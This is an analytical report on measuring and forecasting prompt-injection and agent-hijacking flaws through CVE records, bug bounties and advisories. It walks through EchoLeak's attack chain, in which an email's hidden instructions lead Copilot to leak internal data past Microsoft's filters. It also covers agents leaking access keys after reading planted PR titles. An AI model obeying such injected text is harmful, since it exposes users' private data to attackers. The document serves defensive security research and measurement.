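# Forecasting the growth of prompt-injection and other agent-hijacking vulnerabilities in AI assistants

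## What agent hijacking is and which of its traces can be counted

Agent hijacking is the takeover of an AI assistant through the content it reads. It is usually done by prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. A hijacked assistant that only answers questions will give a bad answer, but an agent, which takes actions through tools over several steps, may forward private email, change files or run code. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, ranks prompt injection first in its list of risks to language-model applications.

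Nobody can count these vulnerabilities directly, but they leave traces: public records, vendors' notices, payments to researchers, and the occasional detected attack. Anyone forecasting the next ten years has to choose one of these traces and understand how it relates to the underlying vulnerabilities.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model processes text as tokens, or word fragments, and predicts each next token from the ones before. An assistant's input includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages that the software has fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that the model receives all of this as one continuous sequence. Developers separate the parts with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. These tags are the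 intended defence against prompt injection, but they are also tokens in the same sequence.

The defence can fail because the model mistakes a web page's text for a user's request, or because it recognises the text as page content and follows it anyway. The output looks the same in both cases. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* presents evidence for the first explanation, finding that how much a model confuses roles predicts which injections succeed, including standard attacks on agents. If that holds widely, better training could lower the success rate substantially without removing the cause.

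Web developers met a similar problem in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. They can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never runs the data. David C argues that current language models allow no such fix because nothing inside them separates instructions from data. Filters for attack text, training that favours the developer's instructions and markers around untrusted text all make a hijack less likely, but they don't create that separation inside the model. A different architecture might. Until one does, a vendor who closes one route to a hijack leaves the underlying weakness reachable by others, and forecasters have little reason to expect patching alone to exhaust the supply of such flaws.

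In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the assistant. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in the standard list of software weakness types, gives a harmless example in which an application asks for two reference numbers and pastes them into a chatbot's prompt. A user who adds a request after the second number gets a pirate poem. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read while working. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate who never logs in to anything hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

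Whether an injection is direct or indirect affects who can attack. A direct attacker needs access to the assistant, while an indirect attacker only needs a way to put text where the assistant will find it. For an email assistant, that means knowing an address. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange attacks by the access the attacker needs, the autonomy of the victim system and the reach of the harm. Their scale runs from direct injection through indirect injection to the exploitation of agents and groups of agents, but they note that the levels overlap and can occur together.

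### What tools and connectors add

A hijacked CV scorer can produce a wrong score. If the same system can also send email and open other candidates' files, whoever hijacks it may be able to do those things too. David C's general rule is that once a model's output drives tools, the impact of an injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker were given those tools directly. Each connector, a link that lets an agent read from or act on another service, therefore adds a place to plant instructions or an action that planted instructions can trigger, and often both. Connectors have become easy to build and find. Zhang and colleagues report more than 10,000 public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for building them.

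Some combinations of agent properties are much more dangerous than others. The developer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Meta's "rule of two" would let an agent have at most two of these properties in any session without human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a conference talk in which the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel called both ideas useful for limiting damage but incomplete, because researchers have already made attacks work with only two of the properties. A forecaster who counted only flaws in agents with all three properties would therefore miss some exploitable flaws.

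Hijacking is also more dangerous when an agent acts autonomously, because a person who approves each action has a chance to notice a strange one. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security published a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let other browser extensions make it read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default, but rated the same flaw critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", a mode in which the reading happens silently.

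### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked data

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the full path from outside content to a leak. Copilot answers office workers' questions by retrieving relevant emails and files and adding them to the model's input. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found the flaw, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out how it worked. In general terms:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains no malware, only text, part of it meant for the assistant.
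2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a work question, and the retrieval step brings the email into the model's input alongside internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes sensitive details from those documents, in a form that makes the display software contact an outside server.
4. The software makes that request automatically, and the details travel with it to the attacker.

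The researchers got past Microsoft's injection detector, its filter on outgoing links and its restriction on which sites the interface could contact. Security people call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, though they do have to use Copilot in the ordinary way. All three parts of Willison's trifecta were present.

Aim Security reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025. In May, Microsoft finished a fix on its own servers that required no action from customers, and both companies disclosed the vulnerability on 11 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* relays the researchers' statement that this was the first zero-click AI vulnerability anyone had discovered. The only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration, and Microsoft reported no exploitation against customers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the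 case when they write of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system.

The lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence here than it would be for a flaw in a program on someone's laptop. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not show up in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own machines. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025. It too has no known victims, but an attack of this type could succeed without leaving the victim any record of it.

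### How a flaw enters the record

EchoLeak's official name is CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and a short record. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. The CNA is often the vendor of the flawed product, as with EchoLeak, whose number Microsoft assigned.

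The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the vendor's CNA the first opportunity to assign a CVE number. If that CNA declines, or does not answer within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct another CNA to number it. The rules recommend but do not require that a CNA assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and disclosure has happened or will happen. This leaves the vendor considerable discretion, but it may not refuse merely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI.

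Several CVE rules affect prompt injection more than ordinary bugs. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, so a researcher who finds new wording that gets past an injection filter may get no record for it. Flaws that a vendor can fix independently should get separate numbers. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and all of them share one number if there isn't. Read literally, this last rule would let someone who thinks language models have no secure use assign a single number to a thousand hijackable assistants. The programme appears to favour separate records. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a working group's draft playbook on when prompt injection and similar problems should get a number, and the group stressed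 that most issues arise in the applications built on models. As long as these questions rest on judgement, two vendors with much the same flaw can decide differently.

Other bodies add information to the record or keep information that never reaches it:

- The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, lists every CVE record and used to add product lists and a severity score to each. Submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and on 15 April 2026 the agency stopped trying to keep up. It now adds details first to records that meet its priority criteria and no longer routinely gives a second score where the CNA has supplied one, as NIST (2026) announced.
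- The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the list of weakness types that serve as labels on CVE records. CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection, joined the list in November 2024. MITRE, which maintains it, warns that indirect injection may call for a different label, so the tag can miss exactly the cases that matter most for agents.
- Vendor advisories are the vendor's own notices. A vendor that is a CNA must keep at least one public place for them.
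- Bug bounties are schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. CNAs may not number a flaw that nobody has disclosed or expects to disclose, and a report that ends in a payment and a quiet fix therefore leaves no CVE record.

Quiet fixes are easiest for hosted services, which the vendor can repair without customers noticing. The rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people other than the vendor need to act. The second reason usually doesn't apply to a service like Copilot. Microsoft still published EchoLeak, using the tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

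Severity scores need the same caution. The usual scale is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The copy of EchoLeak's record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has a score of 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the NVD. The scores differ because Microsoft held that the flaw reached beyond the vulnerable component and allowed some tampering with data, and the NVD's analysts accepted neither point. The NVD has given fewer second scores since April 2026, so later records will more often have only the CNA's score.

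### The chain from flaw to attack

Between a flaw in a product and a number in a yearly total stand several steps. Someone has to find the flaw, report it, and get a record published. For a given year this can be written as

$$R = F \cdot d \cdot r \cdot p$$

where $F$ is the number of unrecorded flaws in products people use, $d$ the share of them that someone finds, $r$ the share of those that finders report, and $p$ the share of reported flaws that become CVE records. Growth in the factors multiplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flaws grow by 20%, the share found doubles, the share reported stays level and the share published rises by a quarter. Records then grow by a factor of 1.2 × 2 × 1 × 1.25 = 3. The count has tripled while the software has become only a fifth worse.

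CVE counts from 2026 are an example. In February, FIRST, the international association of incident-response teams, forecast how many CVE records of all kinds would be published that year. By the end of April, publications were running 46% above that forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. The change was in $p$, or in both $d$ and $p$, so it provides almost no information about $F$.

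AI tools that search for flaws affect every factor after the first, but not equally. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, maintainers and vendors described a flood of machine-written reports, many of them duplicates or false positives. Reports can therefore grow faster than real findings. Ben Edwards of the firm Empirical Security pointed out that a finding becomes a record only after human review and coordination, and Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA described overloaded suppliers as a possible bottleneck. If they are, the yearly total will reflect a surge in discoveries late or only partly.

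The CVE Program may also expand its capacity to number flaws. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms under which leading AI companies could, for an initial six months, assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find, except in products of vendors that are themselves CNAs. If the pilot raises counts, it should therefore do so mostly for open-source projects and smaller suppliers, and hardly at all for assistants like Copilot.

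Exploitation does not always follow the other steps in this chain. An attacker can exploit a flaw that no researcher has reported, and most recorded flaws are never used in attacks. Two speakers at the July forum, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence and Ray Carney of Tenable, said that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number exploited. They were speaking about software in general. The gap is harder to measure for agent hijacking, since some attacks may leave no trace with the victim, but a forecast of records still cannot be used as a forecast of harm.

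### The strict count and the wide count

Not every flaw in an agent is a prompt injection. The strict count takes in only flaws in which injected text misleads the model itself, and EchoLeak is a clear member. The wide count adds ordinary flaws in the software around an agent. The Claude for Chrome flaw belongs there. The assistant's extension waited for the user to click before running one of its built-in tasks, and never checked that the click was genuine, so another extension could fake it. The model did what its own software asked; a conventional check was missing. (Constantin gives no CVE number for it, so it shows the type of flaw and would enter a count of records only with a record of its own.)

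Many cases combine the two. In one that MITRE lists, an injected prompt led a library that turns questions into database queries to run arbitrary code. Such a case belongs in the strict count, once, because the attack depends on misleading a model. A flaw that an attacker could exploit in the same way without the model belongs only in the wide count.

Vulnerability labels are not enough to identify agent hijacking. GCVE (2025) lists CVE-2025-59252, a flaw in Word Copilot, under CWE-77, the label for ordinary command injection, and EchoLeak had the same label for its first eight months. Someone has to read each description, and often the linked research as well. EchoLeak's description refers only to "Ai command injection", so a reader needs the researchers' account to learn that an email misled the model.

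### What a forecast question must fix

"Will prompt injection get worse by 2030?" is too vague for people to agree on the answer. A usable question specifies the event, the data source, the labelling rule and the closing date. EchoLeak shows how much the answer can depend on these choices. According to the change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft's label for the flaw changed from CWE-77 to the broader CWE-74 on 20 February 2026, and the flaw is absent from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

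| What the question counts | Does EchoLeak count? |
|---|---|
| Records with the label CWE-1427 | No |
| Records with the label CWE-77, as of January 2026 | Yes |
| Records with the label CWE-77, as of March 2026 | No |
| Records with a "critical" severity score | Yes by Microsoft's score, no by the NVD's |
| Flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities | No |
| Records in the strict count, after reading the linked research | Yes |

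A well-formed question for the strict count would be:

> How many CVE records first published in 2027 (UTC) will describe a flaw through which injected text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's? The count uses the CVE Program's public list as it stands on 31 March 2028 and excludes records marked as rejected. The description may be in the record itself or in a public reference it links to.

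The count uses each record's publication date, which is exact. The year in a CVE number is less suitable, because a CNA may use the year of disclosure, the year of publication or the year it reserved the number. The source is the CVE list, because the NVD changed its practice partway through the series. The three months between the end of 2027 and the closing date allow for early corrections, as CNAs can reject, merge or split records after publishing them. EchoLeak's label took longer than that to change, but the change would not affect the answer to this question. Two people should classify the records independently, without seeing the CWE label, and a third should settle their disagreements. The number of disagreements should accompany the answer, because a 10% rise means little if the two classifiers disagree on 15% of the records.

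The same wording can be used for each year to 2036, with the dates moved forward. However, the CVE Program issued versions of its CNA rules in May 2024, May 2025 and August 2026, and a later version could change which prompt injections get a record. A ten-year forecast needs a range wide enough to allow for that.

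## Count the CVE records

Counting the records for the strict question takes six steps: searching by weakness label, searching by keyword, removing duplicates, reading each record, assigning it to the strict or the wide count, and dating it by when it was published. The 2026 records make a good trial run because they are still few enough for one person to read.

### Search by weakness label

MITRE released CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, on 19 November 2024, so a series based on this label covers only two years. Three public trackers have pages under that name that count the CVE records with the label. GCVE's page had 19 records in mid-October 2026, vuln.today's had 17 in late November, and the page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, had 32 in early December.

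None of the three pages displays everything it counts:

| Tracker | Date | Total | Records displayed | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCVE | mid-October 2026 | 19 | 10 | Highest CVE numbers |
| vuln.today | late November 2026 | 17 | 10 | Rated "high", newest first |
| CIRCL | early December 2026 | 32 | 10 | Highest CVE numbers |

GCVE and CIRCL both describe their order as "most recent first", but they sort by CVE number rather than publication date. On CIRCL's page, a record that IBM published on 3 December is third, below one from 11 November. The top ten records are therefore not the ten most recently published.

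The totals of 19 and 32 are largely consistent. All ten records on CIRCL's page came out on or after 20 October, so they account for ten of the 13 additions. vuln.today shows two more, for an assistant called OpenHuman, which came out on 5 November with numbers too low to reach CIRCL's top ten. The one unexplained addition is perhaps an older record that received the label later.

vuln.today's 17 is harder to explain, since GCVE already had 19 six weeks earlier. Its tally contains no critical records, while GCVE displays one with a score of 9.8. Either vuln.today lacks that record or it has rescored it, which is possible because it makes severity assessments of its own. A forecaster should report all three totals with their dates and build the series from none of them. GCVE and CIRCL both draw on the CVE Program's own list, which anyone can download whole. It is worth keeping a dated copy,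 because CNAs can change labels after publication, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak's.

The totals, 19 records in the label's first 23 months and then 13 in seven weeks, probably exaggerate the growth in vulnerabilities. CNAs hardly used the label at first, and at least ten of GCVE's 19 records date from 12 May 2026 or later. The security firm VulnCheck, a CNA that numbers flaws in other organisations' products, also contributed to the recent jump. It published four of the ten records that CIRCL displays, and its output of CVE records of all kinds over the preceding 180 days rose from 6,106 in mid-October to 10,299 in early December. Two of the ten records that CIRCL displays have nothing to do with language models.

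### Search by keyword

A search on CWE-1427 misses EchoLeak, which never had that label, so the next step is to search titles and descriptions. Searching them for "prompt injection" still misses many cases. The GCVE and CIRCL pages together display 20 records. On reading, 14 are clearly prompt injections, but only eight of those contain the phrase. The other six use wording such as "crafted prompt", "agentic workflow injection" or content injected "into AI agent instructions". VulnCheck titled one of them, a flaw in the media manager MoviePilot, "Command Injection", although the attacker plants instructions in web pages and file descriptions that the product's model reads.

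Searching for the phrase also returns a record that doesn't belong in the strict count, because nothing in its description depends on a model being misled. "MCP Calculate Server: Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution) concerns a calculator that runs whatever text it receives as program code.

Broader keywords find more flaws and much more noise. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched for CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026 that contained "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". They found 119 and cut them down in four steps:

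1. They removed duplicates and entries marked as reserved or rejected, which left 108.
2. They removed 72 records that did not clearly concern the AI protocol, which left 36. "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare.
3. They removed eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing, which left 28.
4. They removed four with incomplete information or unconfirmed status, which left 24.

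Two researchers then reviewed 30 of the excluded records. He et al. write that both found every exclusion appropriate, but also report 96.7% agreement, which would mean one disagreement in 30. Steps 2 to 4 removed 84 records. Even if a random sample of 30 contained no errors, about six of the 84 could still have been wrongly excluded, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The audit did not cover the records in the final dataset, and at least one of them is there by mistake. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025), describes a fault in a Linux sound driver called "nvhdmi-mcp", but the dataset lists it as a flaw in an MCP server, of type "other". The correct total is therefore at most 23. With so few records, checking each one would have taken little time.

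The dataset is also easy to misuse as evidence about prompt injection. Sixteen of the 24 records are command injection (seven), path traversal (five) or remote code execution (four). In path traversal, an attacker gets a program to open files outside its permitted folder. These familiar types make up 67% of the dataset, or 70% without the sound driver, and prompt injection isn't among the types listed. As He and colleagues point out, an attacker can exploit the server flaws directly, without any language model. Prompt injection was one possible way to attack a connector that Anthropic wrote for the version-control program Git, but someone who controlled the client software could deliver the same attack. By the rule for mixed cases, that record belongs only in the wide count, and so does nearly everything else in the dataset.

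### Remove duplicates and read each record

The three trackers together display 30 entries, of which seven are repeats, leaving 23 different records. Only the CVE number reliably identifies a duplicate, because separate flaws in one product can look almost identical. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, accounts for three of the 23 records. In two of them, a crafted prompt turns off the request for human consent before the agent runs code, and in the third it turns off the masking of passwords and keys. Amazon fixed them in three different versions, so they count as three vulnerabilities under the CNA rules.

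The 23 records concern 19 products. Counting products as well as records helps because a vendor that goes through its tools one by one and publishes a record for each raises only the record count.

Reading the descriptions is enough to exclude two records from the count. CVE-2026-124158 concerns IBM i, an operating system for business servers. A program calls a library without specifying where to find it, so a logged-in user can get their own code to run with administrator privileges. CVE-2026-106020 concerns an installer from Johnson Controls, which makes building-management equipment. Its record lists the attack as "Search Order Hijacking", in which a program loads the attacker's file because it looks in the wrong place first. Neither description mentions an AI model. Both flaws closely resemble CWE-427, the label for software that searches for files in places an attacker can control. That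 label differs from CWE-1427 by a single digit, so a typing error or a wrong menu choice probably caused the mislabeling, though neither company has confirmed this.

The mislabeled Johnson Controls record shows how one error can distort several searches. The record's description begins "Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting vulnerability", apparently because someone pasted the label's name into a standard sentence. A keyword search for "LLM prompting" therefore also finds the record, which seems to confirm the label. vuln.today wrote a new summary that correctly describes search-order hijacking, but it still counts the record under CWE-1427. The US database has added details to fewer records since April 2026, so a second analyst is less likely to correct a CNA's label.

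Sorted by the definitions of the strict and wide counts, the 23 records look like this:

| Decision | Records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 17 | LangAlpha, where instructions on a web page can make the agent run code; Eclipse Theia, where file names in a code project can do so |
| Undecided | 3 | Edge for iOS, Lavish, Kiro Web |
| Wide count only | 1 | MCP Calculate Server |
| Neither | 2 | IBM i, Johnson Controls |

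The undecided records are the ones on which two careful readers would probably disagree. Microsoft describes the Edge flaw only as improper neutralisation of input used for LLM prompting, which allows an attacker "to perform spoofing over a network". The mistaken Johnson Controls sentence has the same form, so a reader can't confirm from the description alone that the Edge flaw is a real prompt injection, though it probably is.

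Lavish, an editor for web pages and similar documents, ran a local server that did not check who was contacting it. A malicious website could use the server to read files on the user's computer, which involves no model, and to queue text for an active AI agent. The first attack belongs in the wide count and the second in the strict count, but one CVE record covers both. The simplest rule is to count a record as strict if any attack it describes depends on misleading a model. This rule fits the wording of the forecast question and would put Lavish in the strict count.

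Kiro Web is Amazon's hosted coding environment. Crafted content could run commands there, but only if the agent was using certain models and repeated the content back to the user. Those models passed on an attacker's text, but it isn't clear that they followed an instruction. The case also raises a difficulty for later years, because a change of model could open or close such a flaw while the surrounding software stays the same.

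Between 17 and 20 of the 23 records (74% to 87%) belong in the strict count, depending on how many of these three are included. The same share of CIRCL's 32 would be 24 to 28. This correction is rough because the displayed records are not a random sample and a second reader might classify one or two of them differently. Still, a forecaster who starts from 32 probably starts too high for what the label covers, before adding the prompt injections that have other labels.

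As with EchoLeak, the record alone is sometimes not enough to decide. VulDB's description of a flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix names a function and a file and then repeats the label's name. Only a linked write-up explains that the agent takes instructions from a project file and can run commands as a result. Classifiers should note when they relied on such a reference.

The strict count also adds one for each flaw, regardless of severity. For example, in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, a logged-in user can get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. In HKUDS Vibe-Trading, a finance agent, a planted document can lead to commands that have full control of the machine or container where the agent runs.

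### Date each record by publication

The MCP dataset also shows how incomplete dates can create a trend. Fourteen of its 24 records fall in January 2025. He et al. explain that many of their sources gave only a year, which their software recorded as 1 January.

They treat seven records in January 2026 as the next clear burst, but most of that cluster is probably an artefact too. They had only a year for 20 of the 24 records. Three of the four with fuller dates must be the ones they place in September and December 2025, so at most one fully dated record falls in either January. At least six of the seven records in the "burst" were therefore placed in January without a known month. The real dates were available, since every published CVE record includes its exact time of publication. The record for the sound driver, for example, was published on 16 December 2025.

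The date in the CVE record can still be much later than the day the flaw became public. VulnCheck gives both dates for six of the records on the GCVE and CIRCL pages:

| Product | Flaw public | CVE record published | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoviePilot | 12 October 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 3 |
| LangAlpha | 15 October 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 5 |
| Vikunja | 22 October 2026 | 8 November 2026 | 17 |
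| OpsTree REMS | 20 September 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 52 |
| HKUDS Vibe-Trading | 29 July 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 84 |
| Context7 | 5 March 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 166 |

The median delay is about five weeks, so some flaws that became public in December 2026 will have records from 2027. This has little effect on a yearly series as long as the delay stays about the same, since each year loses some records to the next and gains some from the one before. It matters more when a CNA works through a backlog, because flaws from several earlier periods then appear in one year. The table probably understates the usual delay because it can't include flaws that are public but still waiting for a CVE number.

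The gap between reserving a CVE number and publishing its record can be even longer. HCL reserved the number for a flaw in its AION software on 5 January 2026 and published the record on 13 August.

### Find the records that the label misses

MITRE advises that an indirect injection may need a label other than CWE-1427 when the prompt uses third-party sources the software should not have trusted. It makes similar exceptions for jailbreaking and for the accidental inclusion of sensitive information. Many CNAs still use CWE-1427 for indirect injection, as VulnCheck did for LangAlpha and the Eclipse Foundation did for Theia, but a CNA that follows the advice more closely will choose another label.

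Some records have a second label, which hints at where the missing ones may be. The two Theia records also have CWE-829, for functions taken from an untrusted source. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record also has CWE-349, for software that accepts untrusted data along with trusted data. EchoLeak had CWE-77 and later CWE-74. A search on these four labels will return mostly ordinary bugs, but adding words such as "agent", "assistant" or "language model" should leave few enough results for people to read.

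The wide count needs a list of agent products, because some records can be found only by searching for the product's name. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2026-41370* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent that receives messages and attachments through chat channels. The flaw let attackers read files through the location given for an attachment. The record's only label is CWE-22, the usual one for path traversal, and neither its title nor its summary mentions AI.

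OWASP's survey of 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents, is one possible starting point. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the five projects with the most security advisories had 118 between them, led by the workflow tool n8n with 57 and Claude Code with 22. An advisory is not the same thing as a CVE record, and most of these may concern ordinary flaws, but the total suggests that the 32 labelled records are a small part of the whole.

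A growing product list introduces its own bias. If a forecaster searches for 53 products this year and 100 next year, the wide count will rise even if no product gets worse. It is better to keep two series, one for a fixed set of products and one for the current list. The same caution applies to even broader tallies, such as the security company TrendAI's count of AI-related CVEs.

Other incidents never receive a CVE number. The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes round-ups of major AI security incidents, and only one of the eight in its round-up for early 2026 had a CVE. This ratio doesn't justify multiplying the recorded number of hijacking flaws by eight, because OWASP selects major cases and describes the round-up as not exhaustive. Even if the eight were a random sample, the share of incidents with a CVE could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 53%.

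Some of the incidents also involve no flaw that a CVE record could describe. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* includes as a leading case the theft of about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to scout their targets and develop exploits, but they did not hijack anyone else's assistant, so the case belongs in neither the strict nor the wide count. A fair estimate of the share of incidents that receive a CVE number would first exclude such cases, and very few incidents would remain.

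The round-ups also don't work as a time series. The first one for 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April and the second covers 1 April to 30 June, so an incident in early April could appear in both. The number of cases fell from eight to six, but the editors chose which cases to include, so the fall doesn't measure how often incidents happen. The round-ups are more useful for testing the search. For each incident that was a hijacking, a forecaster can check whether the label and keyword searches found a record and, if they didn't, whether the searches missed the record or none exists.

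### Estimate the missing records from two lists

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many items are on neither. Biologists use the method to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then look at how many fish in a second catch have marks. Let $n_1$ be the number of records on the first list, $n_2$ the number on the second, $m$ the number on both and $N$ the unknown total. If being on the first list makes a record neither more nor less likely to be on the second, the second list should contain the same share of the first list as it does of the total:

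$$\frac{m}{n_1} \approx \frac{n_2}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

As a small example, vuln.today displays ten CWE-1427 records from 12 May to 23 November 2026, GCVE and CIRCL together display 18, and seven are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 18 / 7, or about 26. The lists contain 21 different records, so about five labelled records would be on neither.

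CIRCL's full total of 32 provides a partial check on the estimate of 26. It includes at least two records from after 23 November, so if it is complete, the period can have no more than 30. The estimate is plausible but imprecise, since it would have been about 23 with one more shared record and 30 with one fewer.

Two records also need to be removed from the lists before making the estimate. The mistaken Johnson Controls record is one of the seven on both lists, and the MCP Calculate Server record is only on the second. Without them, the estimate becomes 9 × 16 / 6 = 24.

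The formula's main weakness is its assumption that the lists are independent. Some flaws are easier to notice than others, so a flaw on one list tends to be more likely to appear on the other. Suppose there are 100 flaws. Fifty are in well-known products and have an 80% chance of appearing on each list, and fifty are in obscure products and have a 10% chance. Each list will then contain about 45 flaws, and the expected overlap is 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 32.5. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 flaws instead of 100. The estimate is too low because the same flaws tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap $m$ and reduces $N$.

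The CWE-1427 lists are a severe case of this. All three trackers copy CVE records and select them by the same label, so none of them can list a prompt injection that has no CVE number or has a different label. The figure of about 26 therefore estimates only the number of labelled records, and adding more trackers like these would not extend it to EchoLeak or similar vulnerabilities.

A better pair would be the CVE records and flaws found in another way, such as those in researchers' own publications. These lists would still be partly dependent. The LangAlpha and MoviePilot records credit the same three researchers and link to write-ups by the security firm Lasso, so both flaws would appear on both lists for a reason other than chance, and the estimate would again be too low. If vendors publish their own notices in place of CVE records, however, lists of notices and CVE records will overlap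 less than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too high.

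## Add bug bounty reports and vendor advisories

Bug bounty programmes and vendor advisories cover some flaws that never receive a CVE record, especially flaws in hosted assistants. Their reports are harder to count, because bounty companies mostly publish growth rates and change the definitions behind them.

### Find the flaws that vendors fix without a number

Security researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three agents that work inside GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent leaked access keys after following instructions that Guan had placed in text it reads as part of its job, such as the title of a proposed code change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed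 sum, but none issued a CVE number or a public advisory. All three flaws belong in the strict count, but no search of the CVE list would find them.

The silence is more surprising here than it would be for a fully hosted assistant, because these tools run in customers' own projects and some customers stay on an old version until they have a reason to upgrade. The CNA rules recommend disclosure in such cases but don't require it. Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10, but its only public response was to change its documentation. Anthropic's bounty rules, published in May 2026, offer $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change, so the company may have put Guan's report in that category.

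The three cases show that the gap exists, but The Next Web picked them because they had no CVE numbers, so they can't show its size. Researchers' own publications are another way to find such flaws. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), for example, describes seven "vulnerabilities and attack techniques" in ChatGPT. Someone would have to read the write-up to decide how many of the seven are separate flaws, since filter bypasses normally don't count.

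| Source | What it adds to CVE records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty platforms' totals | Private reports, including those about hosted services | Vendors that run their own programmes, such as Microsoft and Google; details of each flaw |
| Vendor advisories | Flaws the vendor announced without a CVE number | Quiet fixes |
| Researchers' publications | Explanations of how the attack misled the model | Flaws that the finder kept private |

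Some people who find flaws have little choice but to keep them private. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until it gives written permission.

Adding up the totals from these sources would count many flaws several times. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE record, a Microsoft advisory and a research paper. A single list with a row for each flaw and a column for each source would avoid this. The platforms' totals can't go in this list because they don't identify individual flaws, so they are useful mainly as a check on the rate of growth.

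### Divide HackerOne's 2025 figures by the number of programmes

HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. Compared with the year before, valid reports of prompt injection rose 540%, valid AI reports of all kinds rose 210%, and the number of programmes with AI in scope rose 270% to 1,121.

A rise of 540% means 6.4 times as many reports. With more programmes open to AI reports, some increase would have happened even if each programme had received the same number as before. Dividing by the growth in programmes removes that effect:

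$$\text{prompt injection: } \frac{6.4}{3.7} \approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad \text{all AI reports: } \frac{3.1}{3.7} \approx 0.84$$

Prompt-injection reports per programme rose by about 73%, while AI reports per programme fell by about 16%. Prompt injection's share of all valid AI reports roughly doubled.

However, the number of programmes is a poor divisor. HackerOne (2025) described the 1,121 in its press release as programmes that included AI in scope, but the figure in the full report covers programmes with AI in scope "or with a valid AI report". Williams repeats the wider definition in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, an article on HackerOne's website. Under that definition, a company that never invited AI reports is counted as soon as it accepts one.

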